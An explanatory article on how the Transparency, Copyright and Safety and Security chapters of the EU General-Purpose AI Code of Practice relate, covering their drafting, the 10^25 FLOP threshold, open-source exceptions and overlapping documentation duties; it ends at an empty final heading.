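# How the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's general-purpose AI code relate to its safety and security chapter

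## What the three chapters cover and to whom they apply

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary guide for companies that develop large AI models. It covers one part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. The first two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the third, Safety and Security, applies only to the few providers with the most advanced ones.

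A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems, such as chatbots and coding tools. Its provider is the company or other body that places it on the EU market. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines identify such models by whether their training used more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP) and whether they can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating point operation is a single elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into a model.

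### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the AI Act contains the duties that every provider of such a model owes. SpringLex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the wording, which has four points:

- (a) keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
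- (b) give information to downstream providers, meaning companies that integrate the model into their own AI systems;
- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- (d) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks the models may pose in the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

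The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the upper tier as "additional obligations", so a provider of a model with systemic risk still has to write the documentation, adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. To use the Code for everything it covers, the provider needs all three chapters.

These duties are legally binding whether or not a provider signs the code. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers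 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The voluntary Code supplements the binding law because the Act's wording is very general. For example, the Act requires providers to "put in place a policy" on copyright but leaves open what the policy should contain, so a provider could guess wrong. The Code proposes concrete steps, and Article 53 allows providers to rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard, replaces it. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the service keeps up to date.

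### When a model has systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through products built on the models. Because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, a model that was at the frontier two years ago may no longer have them.

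Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines for counting as a general-purpose model.

A provider can challenge the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk despite its training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). How useful this is depends partly on whether high-impact capabilities alone are enough for classification. On its face, Article 51 treats them as enough, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025)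 argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also meet the separate definition of systemic risk. On that reading, a provider could concede that its model is very capable and still contest the classification.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below it as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, in part because of the specific kind of data the model takes in and produces. For most providers, though, the threshold is what matters in practice.

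### What each chapter contains

The Code consists of Commitments, which are general undertakings, and Measures, which are the specific steps for carrying them out. Numbering restarts in each chapter, so each of the three has its own Measure 1.1. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), counts 40 Measures in all.

| Chapter | Basis in the AI Act | Providers concerned | Commitments | Measures |
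|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | All, except for some open-source models | 1 | 3 |
| Copyright | Article 53(1)(c) | All | 1 | 5 |
| Safety and Security | Article 55 | Those with models that have systemic risk | 10 | 32 |

Four fifths of the Measures thus apply to the smallest group of providers. The full text is easiest to read on *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial site by Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting.

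The Transparency chapter is about record-keeping. By the time a model goes on the market, its provider should have recorded all the facts listed in a template called the Model Documentation Form. The provider updates the record when the model changes and keeps old versions for ten years after the model's release. It also publishes a contact address, answers requests from the AI Office, and passes the relevant parts of the record on to downstream providers. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the model's provider should supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The last Measure covers the quality and security of the records. "Transparency" here mostly means openness towards regulators and business customers, since the chapter only encourages providers to publish the information. The chapter does not cover the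 labelling of chatbots and deepfakes, for which the Act has separate transparency rules. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code for those rules, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Copyright chapter deals mainly with how providers collect training data from the web. EU law lets them copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Providers who follow the chapter write their copyright policy into a single document and assign responsibility for it. Their web crawlers do not circumvent paywalls, and they skip sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. The crawlers also obey robots.txt, a file listing what a website wants crawlers to leave alone, and other accepted machine-readable signals. Providers take proportionate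 technical steps to keep the model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, prohibit infringing uses in their terms, and set up a channel for complaints. The choice of robots.txt was contentious. Marcelin and Apraxine note that its designers had a different purpose in mind and that rightsholders find it too limited, but also that rightsholders have not agreed on a replacement. Following the chapter shows that a provider has an adequate copyright policy, but the courts still decide whether it has infringed anyone's copyright. The crawling Measures cover only crawling by the provider or on its behalf, so for other datasets that third parties scraped, the provider has to consult copyright law itself.

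The Safety and Security chapter sets out a risk management cycle. A provider first adopts a Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them through testing, modelling and estimates of probability and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. It does this using risk tiers that it defines itself, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the provider adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again before proceeding. It also protects the model against theft and describes this process to the AI Office in a Model Report before release. The remaining Commitments cover responsibilities inside the company, serious incidents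 and further record-keeping. Some deadlines are short, such as the two days for reporting an incident that affects critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Much of the difference in length comes from the Act itself. Article 55 covers risk assessment and mitigation in a single clause, which the safety and security chapter has to turn into a full procedure. Even so, *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for giving too little operational guidance on putting its requirements into practice. I think this criticism is fair about the substance, because each provider has to set and justify its own risk tiers, but less so about the steps, which the chapter describes in detail.

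Article 53(1)(d) requires all providers to publish a summary of their training content, but no chapter of the Code covers this duty, so a provider that follows every Measure in the Code must still write the summary. The summary follows a template from the Commission. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists this template separately from the Code. The Copyright chapter describes its commitments as "complementary" to the duty to publish the summary.

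### Open-source models

Article 53 makes an exception for open-source models, which complicates the division between the chapters. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the provider also may not monetise the model. Providers that qualify are exempt from the duties in points (a) and (b), which are the ones the Transparency chapter helps providers meet. Three cases show the effect if, for simplicity, we treat the 10^25 threshold as decisive.

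A company that offers a closed model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has all four Article 53 duties and none of the Article 55 duties. The Transparency and Copyright chapters both apply to it, but the Safety and Security chapter does not.

Now suppose the company releases the same model openly, on terms that meet the conditions. The documentation duties no longer apply, so neither does the Transparency chapter. The company must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, so only the Copyright chapter still applies. Because open licences cannot easily forbid particular uses, that chapter lets the provider simply warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

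The exception does not apply if the open model has systemic risk. The provider must then supply the documentation and meet all the obligations in Article 55, and all three chapters apply. Openness changes only a few details for these models. For instance, the Commitment on security lasts only until the provider makes the parameters available for download, because they no longer need protection from theft.

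When a model is classified as posing systemic risk, the Safety and Security chapter begins to apply, and if the model is open, so does the Transparency chapter.

### How many providers are in the upper tier

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, and repeatedly told the AI Office so, according to a statement that Zacherl reproduces. They based this assumption on the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But the compute threshold is fixed, while the most advanced models keep improving. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it, to make challenges to the presumption quick and reliable, to explore criteria other than compute, or to state that it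 would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

Their worry was reasonable. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* said that a handful of companies developed such models. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* listed 33 models that had probably passed the threshold and another 22 that its researchers could not rule out. Many of these are rough estimates, since companies often do not disclose their training compute. The 33 models came from only twelve developers, some of which may not sell in the EU, so the chairs' figure for *providers* was still plausible then, but it looks less secure for later years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. An alternative threshold, covering only models within a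 factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, even though the EU amended other parts of the Act that year. The same article requires the Commission to adjust the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the threshold, while it had put aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to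 an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Unless the Commission updates the threshold, more and more providers well behind the frontier will have to either work through a chapter written for 5 to 15 companies or persuade the Commission that their models do not belong in the upper tier.

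## How the chapters were drafted together and are now interpreted

The three chapters came out of a single drafting process, which the AI Office organised and thirteen independent experts led. In July 2024 the AI Office invited AI companies, rightsholders, civil society organisations, academics and others to take part. Those it admitted formed the Plenary. Nearly 1,000 people attended its online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

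The Plenary had four working groups. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, Group 2 with assessing systemic risk, Group 3 with technical ways of reducing it, and Group 4 with how companies manage it internally. Participants could join one or more groups, according to the European Commission's (2024) call for participants. The groups' chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and participants commented on them. The AI Office chose these thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from applicants who were experts in the field and had no financial interests at stake.

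| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, transparency | Nuria Oliver | Rishi Bommasani | Transparency |
| 1, copyright | Alexander Peukert | Céline Castets-Renard | Copyright |
| 2, risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl | Safety and Security |
| 3, technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar | Safety and Security |
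| 4, governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel | Safety and Security |

Group 1 therefore consisted of two small teams from the start. According to the Commission's introduction of the chairs, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), Oliver and Bommasani are AI researchers, while Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors. Transparency and copyright probably shared a group because both concern duties that all providers have under Article 53, but they call for different expertise. The nine people who led the other groups had more mixed backgrounds and included Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

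### How a drafting round worked

The chairs' first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and the four groups met to discuss it from 18 to 21 November. The whole Plenary met on 22 November, and written comments were due by 28 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

In the group meetings, participants could give their views, question the chairs, and answer the chairs' questions in live polls. The Plenary then heard a summary of the groups' discussions, which mattered most to people who had joined only one group. Participants also sent 354 written submissions. The chairs held workshops with model providers and presented their work to representatives of EU governments and members of the European Parliament. The second draft appeared on 19 December, so the chairs had three weeks after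 the deadline to deal with the comments and revise the text.

Two more rounds followed the same pattern, though not always in the same order. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists five meetings for the four groups in January 2025, because Group 1 met on Tuesday about transparency and on Friday about copyright. Written comments were due on Wednesday, before both the copyright meeting and Group 4's meeting on Thursday, so participants could not respond in writing to either discussion in that round. The second draft still drew 336 submissions.

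The process also ran late. The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out on 11 March. The final text appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May and three weeks before the rules began to apply. Because the groups shared a timetable, providers waited as long for the two short chapters as for the long one.

### From one document to three chapters

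*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and their ten colleagues, was a single document with one preamble and 22 Measures, numbered consecutively. Measures 1 and 2 covered transparency, 3 to 5 copyright, and 6 to 22 systemic risk. The work of Groups 2, 3 and 4 was still easy to tell apart because risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance each had a heading.

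Three of the draft's four objectives already matched the final chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They concerned, respectively, understanding of models among the companies that build on them, compliance with copyright law, and the management of systemic risk. The other objective, listed first, was the general one of helping providers comply with the Act and helping the AI Office check that they do.

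The second draft had two parts, one for all providers and one for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's notice, the chairs intended to make all parts of the Code "fit together seamlessly" in later versions.

The third draft split the text into separate documents. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offers four downloads: a list of all the Commitments, and one document each for transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The list contained 2 Commitments for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. Groups 2, 3 and 4 had merged their work into one Safety and Security section, while Group 1's two subjects, transparency and copyright, had a section each.

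The list of Commitments published as *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still had a shared preamble, shared objectives and an opening statement from all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs. It also had seven drafting principles for the whole Code, though these fitted some sections better than others. One was that Measures should be stricter at higher tiers of risk, and another was that the Code should recognise new methods that achieve equal or better safety with less effort. Both are useful for the safety text but would not help much in deciding which signals a web crawler should obey, and none of the seven dealt specifically with copyright. Even the chairs' advice on reviewing and updating the Code was in an appendix to the Safety and Security section.

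The final version dropped the common list. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the result as "three separately authored chapters". They contain 12 Commitments in all, six fewer than in March, and the whole reduction was in the safety text. The chapters share their objectives, but each has its own recitals, the introductory clauses that explain the reasons for a text and help readers interpret it. Only the Safety and Security chapter has a glossary. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU governments, confirmed that the Code as a whole was adequate for demonstrating compliance.

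The safety drafters also issued their own closing statement, the one on Zacherl's site that warns about the compute threshold. It is good evidence that the authorship was separate. In March, all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs endorsed the assumption that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk, but in July only those responsible for the Safety and Security chapter explained what would go wrong if that assumption failed. This is understandable, since the threshold makes little difference to the other two chapters.

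The AI Office itself developed the template for the public summary of training content while the chairs were drafting the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 page on the process. The template is therefore not part of the Code. The AI Office acknowledged that the two projects were closely linked, and asked the Code's participants to comment on its preliminary ideas by 31 January 2025.

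### Who had access to the drafters

Unlike the other participants, model providers could discuss each round of drafting with the chairs in separate workshops. Rightsholders had grounds to object, because the companies whose crawling the Copyright chapter would restrict got these extra meetings, while rightsholders had to make their case in writing and in a large online group. Civil society organisations could make a similar complaint about the safety text.

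The Commission's justification was that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. It also promised to share minutes of the workshops with everyone in the Plenary. For the last round, the chairs planned more workshops with civil society organisations and downstream industry, though the Commission's notice on the third draft does not list rightsholders among those invited.

This justification is more convincing for some chapters than for others. Providers know best whether a model evaluation is feasible or what information about a model they can record, so the drafters of the Transparency and the Safety and Security chapters needed to hear from them in detail. The Copyright chapter also raises technical questions, but many of its Measures settle a conflict between two industries, and giving one of them an extra hearing is harder to defend. The minutes would have shown rightsholders what the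 companies had argued, but only afterwards.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Since the Code's publication, discussion has moved to how providers should apply it. The AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce for this purpose on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Office chairs the taskforce, and its members are providers that have signed all or part of the Code.

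Membership of the Signatory Taskforce is voluntary, but most Signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). Members exchange views on how to carry out the Commitments, discuss new research, and may comment on guidance the AI Office is preparing. Their comments do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. The Taskforce meets at least once a year, and the AI Office publishes short summaries of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. A similar body already existed for the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

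Like the drafting process, the Taskforce handles the chapters in one forum but mostly takes them one at a time. It discussed copyright on 13 March 2026 and safety and security on 27 March. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered both chapters as separate topics.

According to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the safety discussion in July was partly about what providers can learn from how people use a model after its release. This information can improve the assessment of systemic risks because tests before release cannot show everything. Taskforce members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which a provider can include in its Framework to reserve the option of changing its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office held that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional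 circumstances and with suitable safeguards. This interpretation is important because a broad clause would let a provider relax its precautions whenever a competitor did.

On copyright, the meeting covered what providers should tell rightsholders about their web crawlers. Providers are expected to publish how their crawlers respond to robots.txt and what else they do to respect reservations of rights, and to offer automatic notifications when this information changes. This is a form of transparency, but it belongs to the Copyright chapter. None of these three meetings covered the Transparency chapter, perhaps because its template leaves Signatories with fewer questions of interpretation than the other chapters do.

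Rightsholders have a weaker position in the interpretation of the code than they had in its drafting. They could join the Plenary and Working Group 1, but only Signatories can be members of the Taskforce. The Taskforce may collect views from third parties, as Werner notes, but that is much less than taking part in a discussion about what rightsholders themselves should be told.

The position of a company that has signed only one chapter, as xAI has done with Safety and Security, is less clear. Werner describes companies as joining the Taskforce as a whole, not a separate section for each chapter. That would suggest that xAI could also attend a discussion of copyright, but does not confirm it. The rules of procedure are in a separate document, the Taskforce's Vademecum, which also lists the members.

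### Guidance on single chapters

The Commission has also published more detailed guidance on parts of the safety text. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from 28 October, covers only Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a provider assigns responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The provider describes this division in its Framework. The report gives a detailed checklist for this Measure and priorities for the Commitment's other two, on resources and on a healthy risk culture. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* also concerns only models with systemic risk.

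The October report interprets the Code much as a lawyer would interpret a statute. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the provision, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. Surrounding text and related law are harder to use here because different people wrote the chapters. The most natural context for a term in the Safety and Security chapter is that chapter's own recitals and glossary. A passage in the Copyright chapter is weaker evidence because it had different authors and a different purpose. The AI Act is a safer common reference, and the chairs relied on it in the first and third drafts, where terms had the same meaning as in the Act unless the Code indicated otherwise.

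## Where the documentation duties overlap

The chairs divided the documentation duties according to the AI Act's annexes, which list what the documentation must contain. The Transparency chapter covers Annex XI, Section 1, and Annex XII. Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers Annex XI, Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

The list for the authorities in Annex XI, Section 1, covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its training process and data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Section 2 adds detailed accounts of how the provider evaluated and adapted the model, and of how the software components around it fit together. Annex XII is a shorter list for downstream providers, who mainly need to know what the model can take in and produce and how to build it into a product.

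The Model Documentation Form combines Section 1 and Annex XII in one template. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, crosses beside each item on the form show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Some facts appear twice, at different levels of precision. For example, the AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while the others get only a range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. For training compute, national authorities get the order of magnitude and downstream providers get nothing. Only downstream providers receive the hardware and software requirements.

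The recommended lengths for the descriptive answers total about 3,000 words, which is not much for a company that can train such a model. Providers don't have to use the template, as long as they record the same information.

Article 53 includes evaluation results in every provider's technical documentation, but the Form has no item for them, probably because Annex XI lists evaluations only in Section 2. A downstream provider that wants these results must therefore find them elsewhere or request them as additional information.

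### Four documents compared

A provider that follows the whole Code for a model with systemic risk keeps at least four sets of records about the model, not counting its Framework and the public training summary. The table compares them, based on the chapter text on Zacherl's site. "Release" here means placing the model on the EU market.

| | Model Documentation Form | Measure 10.1 file | Model Report | Copyright policy |
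|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Transparency | Safety and Security | Safety and Security | Copyright |
| Content | Model properties, uses, training, data, compute, energy | Architecture, integration into systems, evaluations, safety mitigations | Model description, systemic risks, evaluations, mitigations, reasons for release | How the provider complies with EU copyright law |
| Level of detail | Mostly general, with 20 to 400 words per description | Detailed | High-level on the model, detailed on its risks | Not specified, but in a single document |
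| Recipient | AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, each for certain items | AI Office | AI Office | None specified |
| Trigger | Complete at release. Authorities must request it. Downstream providers get their items unasked, and necessary extra information within 14 days of a request | Request from the AI Office | Release, with a possible delay of 15 business days | Placing any general-purpose model on the market |
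| Updating | When the recorded facts change | Kept up to date | When the case for accepting the risks weakens materially, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Kept up to date |
| Retention | Old versions until 10 years after release | At least 10 years after release | No separate period | No period |
| Publication | Encouraged, in whole or in part | Not required | Summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Summary encouraged |

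The Model Report is the only one of the four that the provider must send to the AI Office without being asked. The provider may delay it by 15 business days only if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the provider's reasons for releasing the model and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The general description of the model can come later, which is sensible because the Office most urgently needs to know why the provider thinks the release is safe.

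Both ten-year periods run from the model's release, so a provider can keep one archive for both chapters. If it replaces a version of its model documentation nine years after release, it has to keep the old version for only one more year.

### One model described three times

Suppose a provider launches a language model with systemic risk. It has to describe the architecture in three places.

The provider describes the model's architecture in three documents. The Form asks for a general description, with a recommended length of 20 words, and gives the example "a transformer architecture", the standard design for language models. The Measure 10.1 file needs a detailed description, which would presumably cover the main components and how they are arranged, though the safety and security chapter does not define "detailed". The Model Report needs only a high-level description, but the provider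 must also explain how the model differs from its other models. If the architecture is new and makes models much more efficient or capable, the report should probably summarise its characteristics too, since Measure 7.5 gives this as an example of relevant information.

The provider can therefore reuse its 20 words from the Form in the Model Report and add a comparison. Only the detailed description requires substantial writing, and it has no counterpart in the Form.

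For training data, the Form is the most detailed of the three. It has tick boxes for the types and sources of data, a field for the amount, and descriptive answers with a combined recommended length of 1,400 words. The descriptive answers cover how the provider obtained, selected and processed the data, the data's characteristics, and how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and biases. Measure 10.1 has no item on training data, so the data would come up there only indirectly, for instance if the provider filtered them as a safety mitigation. The Model Report must include a high-level description of the training method and data, for which a shortened version of the Form's answers would probably be enough.

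Intended use looks like the same subject in all three documents, but the questions differ:

- In the Form, the provider describes either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, in line with what it tells customers. It also lists the kinds of AI system that the model can, or should not, become part of.
- In the Measure 10.1 file, it explains how the model is actually integrated into AI systems, as far as it knows.
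- In the Model Report, it describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. This includes the model's role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

A provider might sell a model as a programming assistant and also expect its own researchers to use it heavily to build the next model. Only the first use clearly belongs in the Form. The second is important for systemic risk, so a provider that copied the Form's answer into its Model Report would leave out information the AI Office needs.

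The documents also change at different times. Suppose the provider gives the model new tools after launch, and they extend its capabilities so much that the original case for accepting the risks may no longer hold. The provider must then repeat the full risk assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change, and give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. The Form needs a new version only if the facts recorded in it have changed. Correcting a figure for energy use requires a new version of the Form but does not affect the Model Report.

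### How far a provider can avoid repetition

To avoid duplicate reporting, the Safety and Security chapter lets a provider's Model Report refer to relevant information the provider has already given the AI Office in "other reports and/or notifications".

The rule mostly prevents repetition among the documents required by the Safety and Security chapter. It helps less with the Form, which goes to the AI Office only on request. The Office will usually not have the Form at launch, so the provider cannot refer to it. The Office should have the Framework, which the provider must confirm at least two weeks before release and share within five business days of confirming. It may also have Model Reports on earlier models.

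Even if the AI Office has already requested the Form, the provider's answer may not count as a report or notification. Interpreting the rule broadly enough to count it would fit the rule's purpose, since the Office gains nothing from receiving the same text twice.

A provider could voluntarily attach the Form to its Model Report, but it would give up a protection. When the Office requests information under the Transparency chapter, it must state the legal basis and purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Much of the Form, such as the energy figures, also has little to do with systemic risk. Many providers would probably rather copy a few sentences than hand over the whole document. The Commission also handles the safety documents separately. Its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a document specifically about submitting material on models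 with systemic risk.

The Transparency chapter has no matching rule letting a provider refer to its Model Report instead of recording an item again, but it hardly needs one. Because the template is optional, a provider can keep one detailed internal record and use it for the Form's answers, the Measure 10.1 file and the opening of the Model Report. Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter already requires providers to check the quality and integrity of their model documentation and protect it from unintended changes. A shared record would extend these controls to the safety documents.

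One Model Report may correspond to several Forms. Each Form covers one model and its listed versions, but a provider may write a single Model Report for several models if it cannot explain the risk management for one without the others.

The chapters mostly require different information, and the parts that overlap are short. Keeping the documents consistent is probably the greater burden. If one team maintains the Form and another writes the Model Report, the AI Office may end up with two conflicting accounts of the same model.

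### Where copyright comes in

The Copyright chapter concerns some of the same facts and techniques as the Form and the Model Report, though it refers to neither. The clearest case is data provenance, which the provider records in the Form by ticking the sources it used, including web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic data.

These answers help show which copyright Measures are relevant. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 of the Copyright chapter apply to web crawling by the provider, but not to datasets that others scraped independently. For third-party data, the Form still requires the provider to explain how it obtained the rights, unless the public training summary already contains that explanation.

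The AI Office could compare the Form with the copyright policy and look for gaps. For example, a provider that relied mostly on third-party datasets could have an excellent crawling policy that applied to little of its data. Rightsholders cannot make this comparison because they do not receive the Form. They have to rely on the training summary, the information that providers publish about their crawlers, and the complaints procedure.

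Acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, are relevant to all three chapters. In the Transparency chapter's Form, the provider links to its policy or states that it has none. The ban on infringing uses under Measure 1.4 of the Copyright chapter can go in that policy, in the terms and conditions or in an equivalent document. Under the Safety and Security chapter, tightening usage restrictions is one way to respond to an unacceptable risk, and the provider can monitor breaches of those restrictions after release. One policy can serve all these purposes. A provider that follows the Copyright chapter can truthfully tell the AI Office that it has no acceptable use policy only if the ban is in one of the other documents.

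Measure 1.4 also requires technical safeguards against infringing outputs, and these have the most overlap with the Safety and Security chapter. Measure 5.1 of that chapter gives examples of safety mitigations, including filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. A provider could use all of these for copyright as well.

A provider might use a single output filter to block both long passages from copyrighted novels and instructions for making a pathogen, but it would have separate duties for each function.

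The pathogen function has to be robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat it, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The provider describes this function and its limitations in the Model Report, and in detail in the Measure 10.1 file. The novel function has to be appropriate and proportionate, taking the provider's size into account. It normally does not belong in the Model Report, because copyright infringement is not one of the safety and security chapter's four specified systemic risks. Those are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

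If a new jailbreak defeats the whole filter, the provider may have to reassess the systemic risks and update its Model Report. It also has to consider whether the filter is still an adequate copyright safeguard, but the Copyright chapter does not require a report to the AI Office. Good performance in one area is weak evidence of good performance in the other, since a filter that reliably recognises pathogen instructions may still miss a chapter of a novel.

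The timing also differs for training data. For safety, it may be enough to remove dangerous material any time before training. The copyright Measures on crawling apply earlier, when the crawler visits a site and copies its content. A provider that ignores a robots.txt file and deletes the pages later has still not followed Measure 1.3. The provider would describe both safety and copyright filtering in the Form as part of data curation, and downstream providers also receive that answer.

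### What becomes public and how companies organise it

The Code does not require providers to publish any of the four documents in full. The strongest publication duty is in Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter, which requires providers to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Providers have considerable room to judge whether it is necessary. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. They need not publish a Model Report summary if the model is "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means that it poses no greater systemic risk than a suitable reference model.

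Limited evidence suggests that Signatories are more open with the public than other companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, scored Signatories an average of 11.2 points higher, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens downstream of the model. However, the comparison group was only five companies, and the Signatories may have been more open before they signed.

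OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the public summary of its Framework under the Code and its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer document also mentions a written justification for accepting a model's systemic risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A Model Report must contain both.

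According to OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*, customers can request model documentation through an online reporting form, which also takes complaints about compliance with the Copyright chapter. OpenAI publishes its training-content summaries separately, and its system cards, which contain safety information about particular models, are on another site. Using one form for the Transparency and Copyright chapters while keeping the documents separate seems reasonable, though copyright complaints and technical questions will need different staff to answer them.

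Anthropic also distinguishes legal compliance from its own policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework is for the California law "and other regulatory requirements". That phrase could include the Code, which Anthropic has signed, but doesn't mention it by name.

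## Signing some chapters and not others

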